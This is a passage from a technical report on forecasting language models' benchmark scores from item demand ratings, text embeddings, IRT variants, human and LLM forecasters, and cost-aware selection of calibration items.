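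The ratings can also show that a benchmark's name is misleading. MedCalcBench is supposed to test medical calculation, but the only demand that was both fairly high and varied across its items was attention, the ability to scan a text for relevant details. A prediction based on the name would favor models that are good at medicine and arithmetic.

### From ratings to a forecast

The predictor is a random forest, which averages the forecasts of many decision trees. A decision tree sorts items by a series of yes-or-no questions about their ratings. Suppose Dogwood had attempted thousands of items, and a tree split them by logical reasoning level, with Dogwood getting 90% right at level 2 or lower and 40% right at higher levels. If 60% of the software repair items are at level 2 or lower, the tree forecasts a score of 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 40, or 70%. Real trees use several ratings in turn, and each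 tree in the forest is trained on a different random sample of items.

The researchers trained a separate forest for each of 15 models, using only that model's own results, so the forecast doesn't depend on which other models are in the matrix. But each tested model has to answer many items. On familiar tasks, each forest learned from about 14,500 results, far more than Krumdick and colleagues revealed.

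The researchers compared the forest with two predictors that use an item's text directly. One is another random forest, which uses the average of the item's word embeddings and so ignores word order. The other is Llama-3.1-8B, further trained to predict from the question whether the tested model will succeed. This training took about 300 hours on a graphics processor for each tested model, compared with a few seconds for the forest that uses ratings.

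They ran three tests, hiding random items in the first, whole tasks in the second and whole benchmarks in the third. Each cell below gives the AUROC, followed by the expected calibration error. Both are averaged over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| What the predictor had not seen | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random items from familiar tasks | 0.84, 0.01 | 0.81, 0.03 | 0.84, 0.04 |
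| Whole tasks | 0.81, 0.02 | 0.74, 0.05 | 0.79, 0.08 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75, 0.04 | 0.48, 0.11 | 0.69, 0.12 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings rank items no better than the trained Llama does, though they are better calibrated. They rank new items better than Llama does, and their advantage is largest on new benchmarks. There, the word-embedding predictor's AUROC for GPT-4o fell to 0.40, so it tended to rank the items backwards. Presumably some words that predicted success on the old benchmarks predicted failure on the new ones.

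Like the pooled AUROCs of the agent monitors, these figures partly reflect how well a predictor separates easy benchmarks from hard ones. GPT-4o scored 27.2% on ChemLLMBench, a chemistry benchmark, and 98.8% on TimeDial, a test of reasoning about time in dialogues. On an equal mix of the two, using each benchmark's average as the prediction for all its items would give an AUROC of 0.88. Recognising a hard benchmark is useful in a cold start, because forecasting the task score requires it. But the 0.84 doesn't show how well the ratings identify the hard items within one task.

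Forecasts of benchmark scores can be off by more than 4 points even when the calibration error is 0.04. If a group of similar forecasts contains items from two benchmarks, a forecast that is too high for one can cancel a forecast that is too low for the other. A user who wants to predict the score on a single task would need the error for each task separately.

### Would wider coverage close the gap?

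The researchers give two reasons why the AUROC falls on new tasks and benchmarks. First, the 63 tasks leave gaps in the space of possible demands. Many benchmarks have ratings that hardly overlap with the others', so removing one also removes the only examples of its combination of demands. Second, there are too few very hard items. Even at level 5, the best models' success rates are well above 0%, so there are few clear failures from which to learn their limits.

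They infer from the first reason that training items covering a wide enough range of the demands could raise accuracy on any new task to the level of familiar ones. The way decision trees work supports this. If no training item goes above level 3 in logical reasoning, a tree can't distinguish level 3 from level 5 and gives both the same forecast. More varied training items would fix that particular error.

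But gaps in coverage can't be the whole explanation, because all 15 models answered the same items with the same ratings. If the gaps alone caused the decline, it should be similar for every model. The per-model results in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* show that it isn't. These are simple averages of the AUROC for the predictor that uses demand ratings:

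| Tested models | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six reasoning models | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Nine other models | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The reasoning models and the others lose about the same amount on new tasks. On new benchmarks, the reasoning models lose a further 0.10 and the others about 0.02.

The shortage of hard items might explain this for OpenAI's o1, which got 84% of the items right, but not for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, which got only 56% right. That model's AUROC fell by 0.14 between familiar tasks and new benchmarks, compared with 0.06 for the 90-billion-parameter Llama, which got 65% right. The reasoning models also ran with more randomness in their answers, but that should have lowered their AUROC on familiar tasks too.

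A weaker form of the coverage hypothesis is still possible. The gaps in coverage may be mostly among difficult items, where the older kind of model predictably fails and only a reasoning model's result is uncertain. Filling those gaps would then improve predictions most for reasoning models, where improvement is most needed.

Predictions for a new task may also be unable to match the figure for familiar tasks. From the 19 numbers per item, a forest can partly infer which benchmark an item came from and learn how the model does on that benchmark, including for reasons the ratings miss, such as an awkward answer format. It can't learn this from other benchmarks' items, however well they cover the demands. The hypothesis could be tested by training forests on the same number of items with narrower or wider coverage, then comparing them on the same new benchmarks. The *Nature* version still presents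 it as a suggestion.

The predictor may not need all 19 numbers. The preprint reports that forecasts using the six most important were about as accurate as those using all 19, and that atypicality, volume and unguessability account for an important part of the predictability. The forest therefore learns partly from how a question is built, which is useful for forecasting but is weak evidence about ability.

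### Computing an item's loadings from its text

Multidimensional IRT learns an item's loadings from other models' answers. Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, compute them from the question's embedding instead. For model i and question j, their contextual IRT model is

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)), where θ = αᵢ + uᵢ · φ(eⱼ)

Here αᵢ is the model's baseline, uᵢ is a list of its abilities and eⱼ is the question's embedding. A neural network, φ, turns the embedding into a short list of loadings. The dot means multiplying each ability by the matching loading and adding up the products.

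Suppose a model has a baseline of 0.5 and abilities of 1 and −0.5. If the network assigns a question the loadings 0.8 and 0.4, θ is 0.5 + 0.8 − 0.2, or 1.1, and the chance of a right answer is 0.75. If the loadings are −1 and 0.4, θ is −0.7 and the chance is 0.33. Both calculations can be done before any model has answered the question.

Shang and colleagues tested this on 11 scenarios from HELM, each with between 436 and 29,407 questions. A scenario is what this report calls a task, such as recalling facts from Wikipedia or solving mathematics problems. They fitted the formula on 80% of one scenario's questions, then tested it on questions not used in the fitting, both from that scenario and from each of the others. Repeating this for every scenario gave 121 results, 11 for prediction within a scenario and 110 for prediction across scenarios.

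They calculated the AUROC in two ways. The first compares models on a given question and measures whether those that got it right had higher forecasts than those that got it wrong. The second compares questions for a given model in the same way. Within a scenario, the method did well on both. Across scenarios, it could still partly rank models on a question, though results differed widely between pairs of scenarios. Its AUROC for ranking questions for a model was much closer to 0.5, the value expected from random guessing.

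### Ranking models is easier than ranking questions

The formula shows why the two results differ. When models i and k attempt the same question j, the difference between their forecasts on the θ scale is

(αᵢ − αₖ) + (uᵢ − uₖ) · φ(eⱼ)

The first part is the difference between their baselines, which doesn't depend on the question. A model that is better than another at recalling facts will usually be better at mathematics too, so the ranking can be mostly right even if the network misreads the question.

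When the same model attempts questions j and m, its baseline cancels out and leaves

uᵢ · (φ(eⱼ) − φ(eₘ))

When no model has attempted a task, the network must estimate the task's difficulty from its text alone. A network trained on factual questions may learn that obscure names make a question hard, but this doesn't help with mathematics problems, where difficulty may depend on the number of steps.

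A user choosing between models for a new task mainly needs to rank the models, and a user deciding which questions to hand to a person needs to rank the questions. Neither ranking gives the score. The baseline αᵢ reflects how often the model succeeded in the training scenario, so a formula fitted on an easy scenario will tend to predict too high a score on a hard one, even if it ranks the models perfectly.

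It isn't clear how much the text helps in ranking models across scenarios. Shang and colleagues compared their method with a rule that ignores the question and ranks models by their average score in the training scenario. Their method consistently beat this rule within scenarios, but they did not make the comparison across scenarios, where the rule might do just as well.

The grid also shows the 90th percentile of the AUROC in each cell, not the average or median. A value of 0.8 for ranking models would mean that a tenth of the questions scored above 0.8. The typical question could still score near 0.5, and the method could rank the models backwards on some questions.

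Chance alone can raise a 90th-percentile AUROC. If 95 of 100 models get a question right, the AUROC depends heavily on where the five failures fall in the ranking. Random forecasts for such questions would produce AUROCs with a standard deviation of 0.13, and about a tenth would exceed 0.67. For models that get half of 1,000 questions right, the standard deviation is only 0.02, and about a tenth would exceed 0.52. This difference may explain some of the apparent advantage of ranking models over ranking questions.

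Reporting the 90th percentile also strengthens the negative result. If that percentile is close to 0.5 for ranking questions, about nine models in ten did no better. However, each version of the formula learned from only one scenario, which is a severe test. A network trained on ten scenarios might learn more general signs of difficulty and do better on the eleventh.

### From MMLU-Pro to BIG-Bench Hard

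*PredictaBoard* includes a similar transfer test. It trained predictors on part of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and tested them on the rest of MMLU-Pro and on all 5,761 items of BIG-Bench Hard. It combined four text representations with three standard classifiers and applied each combination to 41 models, for 492 model-predictor pairs. Only 38 of the models had results on BIG-Bench Hard.

Most predictors were close to random guessing even on unseen items from MMLU-Pro, and only a few approached an AUROC of 0.7. These predictors aren't necessarily worse than those in the demand study. A single benchmark has less contrast between easy and hard tasks, so recognising which task an item belongs to raises a predictor's AUROC less.

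Results on BIG-Bench Hard were worse, especially in calibration, as one would expect from a predictor trained on one benchmark. If a model gets 40% on MMLU-Pro, the predictor learns to make forecasts that average about 40%, but it doesn't learn to adjust them for a benchmark that is easier or harder overall.

*PredictaBoard* also measures the share of items a user could safely give to the model. The user sets a maximum error rate, and the predictor accepts as many items as it can while keeping the model's error rate on them below that limit. For the best pairs of model and predictor on MMLU-Pro, the share of accepted items fell sharply when the limit went from 20% to 10%. The shares were even lower on BIG-Bench Hard, where different pairs performed best. Results on familiar items are therefore an unreliable guide to which predictor will work best on a new task.

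### Transfer between three mathematics tests

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) report a much more successful transfer in *Beyond Scores*. They divided mathematics into 35 abilities: 22 areas of knowledge, such as polynomials and probability, and 13 kinds of thinking, such as breaking a problem into parts. A language model marked which abilities each item needs, and experts checked a tenth of its work. Unlike the demand ratings, these marks are only yes or no, so they don't record how much of an ability an item requires.

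The method estimates each model's 35 abilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, from its results on one test. For a new item, it subtracts an assumed difficulty of 0.5 from each ability the item needs, because the real difficulty is unknown. A small neural network then turns the differences into a probability, constrained so that a higher ability never lowers the forecast. If a model's ability is 0.8 in polynomials and 0.4 in combinatorics, the differences are 0.3 and −0.1, so the model should do better on a polynomial item than on a combinatorial one.

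The tests were the mathematics parts of MMLU and MMLU-Pro, and MATH500, which has 500 problems that require written answers rather than multiple choice. For 41 models, the AUROC was 0.80 to 0.89 on new items from the same test and 0.77 to 0.86 on items from a different test. These figures measure how well questions were ranked for a given model, a problem on which the contextual IRT model performed close to chance across scenarios.

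Transfer was best between the most similar tests. Averaged over the 41 models, the AUROC was 0.84 in both directions between MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which are both multiple-choice, and 0.79 from MMLU to MATH500. Some of MMLU-Pro's questions came from MMLU, so some of the "new" items may have been nearly the same as items the method had learned from.

The results are surprisingly good for a method that uses no information about difficulty beyond the list of abilities. They are well above the 0.7 or so that the best predictors in *PredictaBoard* reached on MMLU-Pro as a whole, and they are similar for models of very different strength. The study's comparisons don't help explain this. IRT with one ability was bound to score exactly 0.5, because it gave every new item the same difficulty and so made the same forecast for a given model on all of them. A predictor that guessed difficulty from the text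 would have been a more demanding comparison.

Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to physics, chemistry and computer science, with AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.79. For each subject, they drew up a new list of abilities and trained the method on items from that subject. The AUROCs therefore show that the procedure can be repeated in other subjects, but not that a model's results in mathematics can be used to predict which chemistry questions it will get right.

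### How far away is the new task?

All the target tasks in these studies were unseen, yet the results range from close to guessing to an AUROC of 0.86. Differences in methods, models and measures explain some of this range. But accuracy also varied within single studies, where those differences matter less, depending on how far the new tasks were from the known ones. The AUROC of the predictor that uses demand ratings fell by 0.03 when the tasks were new and by 0.09 when the benchmarks were new. A new task from a familiar benchmark often shares its format and question style with tasks that the predictor has seen. The low cold-start error in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* fits the same pattern, since the language was new but the problems were not.

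The subject of a task is a poor measure of this distance. GSM8K and OlymMATH Hard are both mathematics benchmarks, but a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek got 90.5% on the first and 13.3% on the second. The demand ratings account for much of the difference. A typical GSM8K item is at level 2 for quantitative reasoning and level 1 for logical reasoning, while items in OlymMATH Hard are around level 4, and even 5 on some scales. The model's abilities on those two scales are 4.5 and 4.3, which means it succeeds about half the time at those levels when no other demand is higher. A predictor trained only on GSM8K results would have no failures at high levels to learn from.

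The law firm could use ratings in the same way before trusting a forecast for its leases. Suppose a language model rates 200 lease questions, and 150 of them have combinations of demands that are common among the items the predictor learned from. The other 50 include so much text that they rate 5 for volume, but none of the predictor's training items rate above 3. The forecast for the 150 questions is based on similar items, provided that the rubrics capture what makes lease questions hard. For the other 50, a random forest would reuse its forecast for level 3, which would probably be too high, so the firm should run the model on those questions.

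## People and language models as forecasters of test results

A person or a language model can forecast a score from a written description of a test, using background knowledge that no score matrix contains. They may already know the score, so any evaluation of their forecasts has to distinguish prediction from recall.

### Forecasting from a written description

*Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* collected 2,290 results from 1,519 papers, all for OpenAI's GPT-4 or GPT-4o. For each result, a language model wrote a description of the task, the source of its data, the scoring method and the prompt, leaving out the benchmark's name and any results. The forecaster reads the description and predicts the score on a scale from 0 to 100.

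The researchers split the cases by date to control for memory. Papers from 2025 came out after the forecasters' training data ended, so the forecasters could not have read them. These are the mean absolute errors in points:

| Forecaster | 767 cases from 2023–2024 | 1,523 cases from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all the true scores | 21.4 | 23.0 |
| Scores of the most similar descriptions | 19.9 | 21.2 |
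| Qwen3-32B, an open model | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5 | 14.7 | 14.6 |

A forecaster that relied on memory should have done much worse on the 2025 papers, but GPT-5's error hardly changed, although the correlation between its forecasts and the true scores fell from 0.69 to 0.62. Testing on 2025 papers doesn't fully rule out memory, because 974 of the 2025 cases use benchmarks from other papers, which may have reported similar scores earlier. But GPT-5's error was only slightly larger on new benchmarks (15.1 points) than on established ones (14.7).

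In a stricter test in September 2025, the researchers forecast 79 results from newly released papers before search engines had indexed them. GPT-5's error was 15.0 points without web search and 14.0 with it, compared with 25.5 for predicting the average score. Unrestricted web search avoids revealing the results only when the papers are this new. On the main collection, GPT-5's built-in search made about 70% of the source papers identifiable, so the researchers replaced it with a search tool that excluded those papers.

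GPT-5 also stated its confidence in each forecast. For results measured as accuracy, the error fell to 9.9 points when the researchers kept only high-confidence forecasts. Users can't count on this lower error, because GPT-5 may not have high confidence in its forecast of the result they need. In the September test, only 23 of the 79 forecasts had a stated confidence above 50%, and their average error was 9.3 points.

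Because every case concerns GPT-4 or GPT-4o, this is mostly a test of predicting how hard tasks are. It suggests that a language model could roughly estimate the scores in the empty software repair column of the invented matrix, but it provides little evidence that the model could tell whether Dogwood or Birch would do better there.

### Hiding the names

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested GPT-5.5 on the other kind of extrapolation, where other models already have scores on the target benchmark. For each hidden score, they picked the five models whose known scores correlated most closely with those of the model being predicted. They showed GPT-5.5 these models' results and asked it for the missing score. One version of the prompt gave the real names of the models and benchmarks, and the other replaced them with anonymous labels.

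| Predictor | Median error in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with real names | 3.50 |
| GPT-5.5 with names hidden | 4.70 |
| BenchPress (matrix completion) | 4.63 |

With real names, GPT-5.5 could recall the hidden score from a leaderboard and ignore the five examples, and its error wouldn't show whether it had recalled the score or inferred it. Only the blind version tests inference from the revealed scores, because GPT-5.5 then has little other information. In that version it did no better than BenchPress, which also costs much less to run because it doesn't need a separate query for every score.

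The 1.2-point improvement from including names may not come entirely from remembered scores. GPT-5.5 can also infer from a name that a benchmark tests coding, say, or that a developer's models are usually good at it. This knowledge is legitimate and would still help predict results on a private test. Measuring how much it helps would require a third version with real names and scores produced after GPT-5.5's training ended.

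### Results that nobody has published

Researchers can rule out remembered scores by producing the results themselves. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, using eight old machine-learning contests with tasks such as spotting toxic comments and predicting taxi fares. Language models proposed ideas for changing a working program, and the researchers measured how each change affected its score. Five language models then predicted the new score from the old score, the idea and the code.

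Claude Opus 5.5 was the best forecaster over 269 changes. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49 with the outcomes, and it got the direction of the change right 82% of the time. Kimi K3 was the worst, with an R² of 0.13. Accuracy on one contest was a poor guide to accuracy on another. GPT-6 Astra's R² was 0.81 on one contest and 0.02 on another, so a forecaster needs to be tested on many tasks.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes, because a line fitted to the predictions against the actual changes has a slope below 1 (0.61 for Claude Opus 5.5). But a good forecaster with incomplete information would show the same pattern. If it can't tell which of ten promising ideas will be excellent, it should predict a moderate gain for all ten, and will then underestimate the excellent one. For someone relying on the forecasts, it is more useful to know how large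 the actual changes were for a given prediction. Dividing R² by the slope gives this ratio, which for Claude Opus 5.5 is 0.49 / 0.61, or about 0.8. Actual changes were about 20% smaller than it predicted, and the shortfall was greater for the other four models.

Language models can also forecast their own results. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python problems, and separately had them attempt the problems. Most models' estimates were better than chance at separating the problems they would solve from the ones they would fail. The experiment excluded hidden reasoning because a reasoning model could solve the problem before giving its estimate.

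### How people generalise from one answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how seeing a model's answer to one question changes a person's expectations about another. They call this the human generalization function. Online participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, then saw the model's answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The study gathered 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks in MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard.

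For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would change people's minds, and used it to choose most of the later questions. On new pairs, BERT's predictions of whether beliefs would change had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a rule that used only whether the first answer was right. People changed their beliefs more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

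The researchers then compared these expectations with the results of eight real models, using BERT's estimates in place of people's beliefs. With b for the believed chance of success and y for the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), each forecast scores

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

A user would use the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), so a larger α suits a more cautious user. When this threshold was 50% (α = 1), GPT-4 matched expectations best, with a normalised score of 0.569. At 99% (α = 99), it was the worst of the eight models, with 0.379. Vafa and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models can give people false confidence.

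The evidence for that ranking is thin. The best score at the 99% threshold was 0.392, from a much weaker model called Alpaca, and the comparison used only 500 sampled pairs. At that threshold, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong. The scores imply that people would have given both GPT-4 and Alpaca about a 60% chance of getting those questions right. The larger problem is that people couldn't identify the failures of any model.

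One reason may be that people judge an item's difficulty for an AI by its difficulty for humans. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave 414 school mathematics questions to people and to ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right and people 67%, but the questions people found hard were no harder for ChatGPT than the others. The 911 participants who forecast ChatGPT's results still expected it to do worse on those questions. They also lowered their expectations more after seeing it fail on an easy question than after seeing it fail on a hard one.

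This mistake may be specific to an old model and a narrow range of questions. The demand ratings in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* are loosely related to the share of people who can answer an item, and they do help predict AI results.

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. This is a reasonable starting assumption, given the strong general factor in AI scores, but someone who keeps it despite contrary results can't learn which tasks a particular model does unusually well or badly on. Even when abilities are closely related, one answer is weak evidence about most other questions, so the finding doesn't necessarily conflict with the unchanged estimates in Vafa and colleagues' study.

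### Games and surveys

In 2022, a commenter on Buck's *The case for becoming a black-box investigator of language models* suggested that people could test their understanding by predicting which BIG-bench tasks a model could do before looking at the results. Carlini's *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (2023) is a similar public game in which players see a question and enter the probability that GPT-4 answers it correctly. The 28 questions range from the capital of France to the best move in a chess position.

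The game uses log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the player gave to the correct outcome. Always answering 50% gives a loss of 0.69. On Carlini's results page, other players' average loss works out to 1.40 over the 28 questions, and only two questions have an average below 0.69.

The typical player may still have done better than a coin, because log loss penalizes extreme mistakes so heavily that a few players can dominate the average. If nine players give the true outcome a 70% chance and a tenth gives it 0.1%, their average loss is 1.01, although nine of the ten beat the coin. Carlini also asked visitors to send in questions that reveal surprising abilities or weaknesses, and scores on such questions understate how well people predict ordinary ones. The game covers GPT-4 as it was at launch, so its answers are weak evidence about current models.

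A later survey asked for forecasts of results that did not yet exist. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), it ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents. They predicted the best score that any AI would reach on named benchmarks by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the outcomes, including these four in percentages:

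| Benchmark | Score at the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The median forecast missed by 10 points on average, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 40. Some respondents had an advantage because OpenAI announced its o3 model during the survey, raising the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best SWE-bench score to 71.7%. Even a forecast of no change from those higher scores would have missed by 30 points. The survey is good evidence that a crowd can anticipate a year of progress on benchmarks with known scores. It is weaker evidence that any one person can, because individual errors partly cancel out in a median.

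Another group of forecasters did much worse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a tournament in which superforecasters, who have strong records in earlier forecasting contests, gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that AI later made on four benchmarks. Specialists gave it 24.6%. Results on the four benchmarks probably rose for the same reasons, so the four underestimates are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

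### Experts against language models

*Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* also tested people. Six graduate students and a professor, all specialists in language processing and machine learning, each predicted 20 accuracy scores from the same descriptions GPT-5 had read. Their error was 19.6 points, compared with 13.6 for GPT-5 and 21.7 for predicting the average score every time.

GPT-5's lead is large, but the experts' lead over the average is doubtful. Their error was only 2.1 points lower, and if the gap typically varied by 15 points from case to case, the mean gap over 140 cases would have a standard error of 1.3 points. The experts were told to spend two or three minutes on each forecast and could not look anything up.

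People did better than GPT-4o in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), which gave both the same evidence about 100 advances in AI. People got 73.0% of the yes-or-no questions right, and GPT-4o got 52.5%. This doesn't really conflict with the GPT-5 study, because GPT-4o is a much older model. Many of the advances had already happened, and the researchers told people to skip any they recognised. This is a weak control, since someone can half remember a result without recognising it.

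### A fair test of a human evaluator

None of these studies gave experts a model's results on several tasks and asked them to forecast its results on others, so they don't show how well a professional evaluator extrapolates. A fair test of an evaluator who claims to understand Dogwood would reveal Dogwood's results on some calibration tasks and ask for forecasts on target tasks that nobody has yet run it on. The evaluator then couldn't rely on remembered scores, and would have to record the forecasts before the tests begin.

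In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the rest of a training run from its first 20%. Before running any model, they froze most of their test data with content hashes, digital fingerprints that change if anyone alters a file. An evaluator could hash a file of forecasts in the same way to guard against later changes. However, a hash doesn't prevent a model from remembering published results, and these training runs were already public.

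The forecasts should be probabilities, because a verdict such as "Dogwood can handle contracts" could describe a score of 60% or 90%. The evaluator could instead give Dogwood an 80% chance of scoring above 50% and a 30% chance of scoring above 65%. The Brier score suits such forecasts because it can't exceed 1, so one confident but wrong forecast worsens the overall result less than it would under log loss.

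The test also needs many distinct tasks. Suppose the evaluator's error is on average 3 points lower than a statistical method's, but the gap has a standard deviation of 10 points across tasks. With ten unrelated tasks, the standard error of the average gap is 3.2 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. With 100 unrelated tasks, the standard error is 1 point. Adding more items to the same ten tasks would help little, because most of the variation is between tasks.

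The statistical method should receive the same revealed results as the evaluator. Zhao and colleagues express such comparisons as a skill score, which is 0 for a forecaster no better than the baseline and 1 for a perfect one. Their baseline repeats the last value seen. In a simple version that uses the average score as the baseline, the seven experts would get 1 − 19.6/21.7, or 0.10, and GPT-5 would get 0.37. Matrix completion would be a harder baseline to beat when other models have taken the target tasks.

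An evaluator who beats the baseline may still know more about the tasks than about the model. To check this, the testers could run Birch on the same tasks and score the Dogwood forecasts against Birch's results, after adjusting for the difference in the two models' general strength. If the forecasts fit Birch's results just as well, the evaluator has predicted which tasks are hard but has not shown any knowledge specific to Dogwood.

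## Which tasks to calibrate on

Someone who pays for tests can often choose which results to give the predictor, and the best choice depends on what needs to be predicted. A good short version of an algebra test contains items that represent the rest of the test. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) found that short versions drawn from a whole benchmark compared models almost as well on fresh items as on the original ones. Short versions built for a single subtask did slightly worse on fresh items. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt found that even a random sample combined with a regression is hard to beat within one benchmark.

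A short algebra test can predict Dogwood's algebra results very well and still give little information about how it will do in contracts. A calibration set for extrapolation has to reveal the abilities that the target tasks share with other tasks, even if it summarises none of the calibration tasks well.

### How much one answer reveals

In item response theory (IRT), Fisher information measures how much an answer to an item can narrow the estimate of a model's ability. With α for the item's discrimination and p for the model's chance of answering correctly, it is

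information = α² × p × (1 − p)

The item used earlier to illustrate IRT had a discrimination of 1.5, and a model with ability 1.0 had a 0.68 chance of answering it correctly. The item's information for that model is 1.5² × 0.68 × 0.32, or about 0.49. Information peaks at 0.56 for this item, when the chance of a correct answer is 0.5. If the model had a 0.98 chance, the information would be only 0.04, because the result would be almost certain in advance.

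Information from separate items adds up, and the variance of an unbiased ability estimate is at least 1 divided by the total. Ten items with information of 0.49 each total 4.9, so the standard error is at least 1/√4.9, or about 0.45, on a scale where abilities have a standard deviation of 1.

An adaptive test recalculates the information after every answer. Dogwood's estimated ability was 0.49 after one right and one wrong answer, so among items with equal discrimination, the next one should have a difficulty close to 0.49. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) is one of several works that choose items for language models this way.

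### Aiming at the target tasks

This form of Fisher information covers only one ability. When a model has several abilities, an item can be very informative about one that the target tasks hardly use. Krumdick and colleagues therefore use V-optimal selection, which picks the item that most reduces uncertainty in the forecasts for the target items.

Suppose Dogwood has a general ability and an ability to read long texts. Both are equally uncertain, with a variance of 1, and they are unrelated. An algebra item draws only on the general ability, while a chemistry item about a long passage draws equally on both. Each has a discrimination of 1, and Dogwood has a 0.5 chance on each, so α²p(1 − p) is 0.25. For a target item with a discrimination of 1, an answer reduces the variance of the forecast (on the scale inside the IRT formula) by

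0.25 × c² / (1 + 0.25 × v)

Here v is the current variance of the combination of abilities that the candidate item draws on, and c is the covariance between that combination and the target's. If contracts items draw equally on both abilities, c and v are both 2 for the chemistry item, and the reduction is 0.25 × 4 / 1.5, or 0.67.

| Target | Variance now | After the algebra item | After the chemistry item |
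|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts (both abilities) | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.33 |
| Short arithmetic (general ability only) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The chemistry item is much better for predicting contracts and slightly worse for predicting arithmetic. Selecting by total Fisher information would pick the chemistry item in both cases, because that measure doesn't depend on the targets. With many target items, V-optimal selection adds up the reductions, giving more weight to targets with higher discrimination. It needs the target items' loadings, so Krumdick and colleagues' version doesn't work in a cold start.

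In their tests, V-optimal selection did well with few items, but selecting by ordinary Fisher information with a single ability did about as well up to 32 items. Choosing each item based on the model's earlier answers worked better than using a fixed set, except at the largest budgets. With about 64 items or more, simpler selection rules, such as dividing the items evenly between tasks, did about as well as random choice.

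Plain linear regression overtook V-optimal selection with fixed sets at 1,024 items. With that many results, the IRT method's three abilities probably leave out detail that a separate regression for each target can use.

### Dividing by the cost

Krumdick and colleagues also divide each item's selection score by the average number of tokens (pieces of text) that the training models read and wrote on it. If the chemistry item takes 2,000 tokens and the algebra item 300, the algebra item gives twice the reduction per token for contracts, 0.67 against 0.33 per thousand tokens. But each further algebra item gives a smaller reduction, because algebra items don't test the reading of long texts. After four of them, the chemistry item gives the larger reduction per token, assuming that Dogwood's chances stay at 0.5.

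Accounting for each item's token use during selection reduced the tokens needed to reach an error of 7 points from 141,000 to 22,000. Random selection needed almost 400,000. Choosing only the items that use the fewest tokens did poorly, so low token use alone can't explain most of the saving.

The tasks the method picked show the same balance. When it ignored costs, it often chose items from SQuAD, several MMLU-Pro subjects and two relatively expensive tasks, intermediate algebra and DROP (questions that require reasoning about a passage). When it took costs into account, those two dropped out of the ten most-used tasks, and it chose many more items from SQuAD and from MMLU's miscellaneous subject, where an answer uses only about 120 tokens. Other inexpensive tasks, such as CommonsenseQA, were not among the ten.

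The expected cost is based on the training models, none of which is a reasoning model, so it could be misleading for a model that produces long reasoning on items that other models answer briefly.

Choosing the cheapest options first worked better in *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026), which selects whole benchmarks or subjects instead of single items. On MMLU, taking the shortest subjects first explained a share of variance within about 0.01 of the best cost-aware method's, and slightly more than that method at some budgets. The two results are compatible because a shorter subject in Smola's test has fewer questions, but each may be as informative as those in a longer subject. The cheapest items in Krumdick and colleagues' collection come from different kinds of task, some of which provide little information.

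Ignoring the number of questions in each subject made predictions much worse at the smallest budget, 1% of MMLU's questions, which is enough for only one small subject. A choice that accounted for subject size explained 84% of the variance in the other subjects' scores, compared with 71% for a random choice and 37% for a ranking that ignored size. The number of questions can also be a poor measure of the compute a benchmark needs. Its rank correlation with the number of tokens was 0.83 across the benchmarks in one part of HELM, but only 0.14 in another part.

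### Why more tasks help

Spreading a fixed number of items over more tasks generally reduced Krumdick and colleagues' extrapolation error, probably in part because unrelated interactions tend to cancel out. If the predictor estimates a model's general strength from N items divided equally among T tasks, and σ is again the standard deviation of the interactions, the variance of the estimate is roughly

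σ²/T + p(1 − p)/N

With an interaction of 8 points and a 70% success rate, 128 items from one task give a standard error of 9.0 points. Quadrupling the items reduces it only to 8.3, while spreading the original 128 over 16 tasks reduces it to 4.5. Varied tasks can also reveal separate abilities, which may be why IRT with several abilities outperformed IRT with one by more as the number of tasks and items increased.

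This calculation treats every item as equally easy to obtain, but each extra benchmark needs its own software and checks. Spreading a small budget of questions over many benchmarks can waste most of it on setup. When Smola counted the setup for each benchmark as 10 questions, choosing questions at random used 82% of a 110-question budget on setup.

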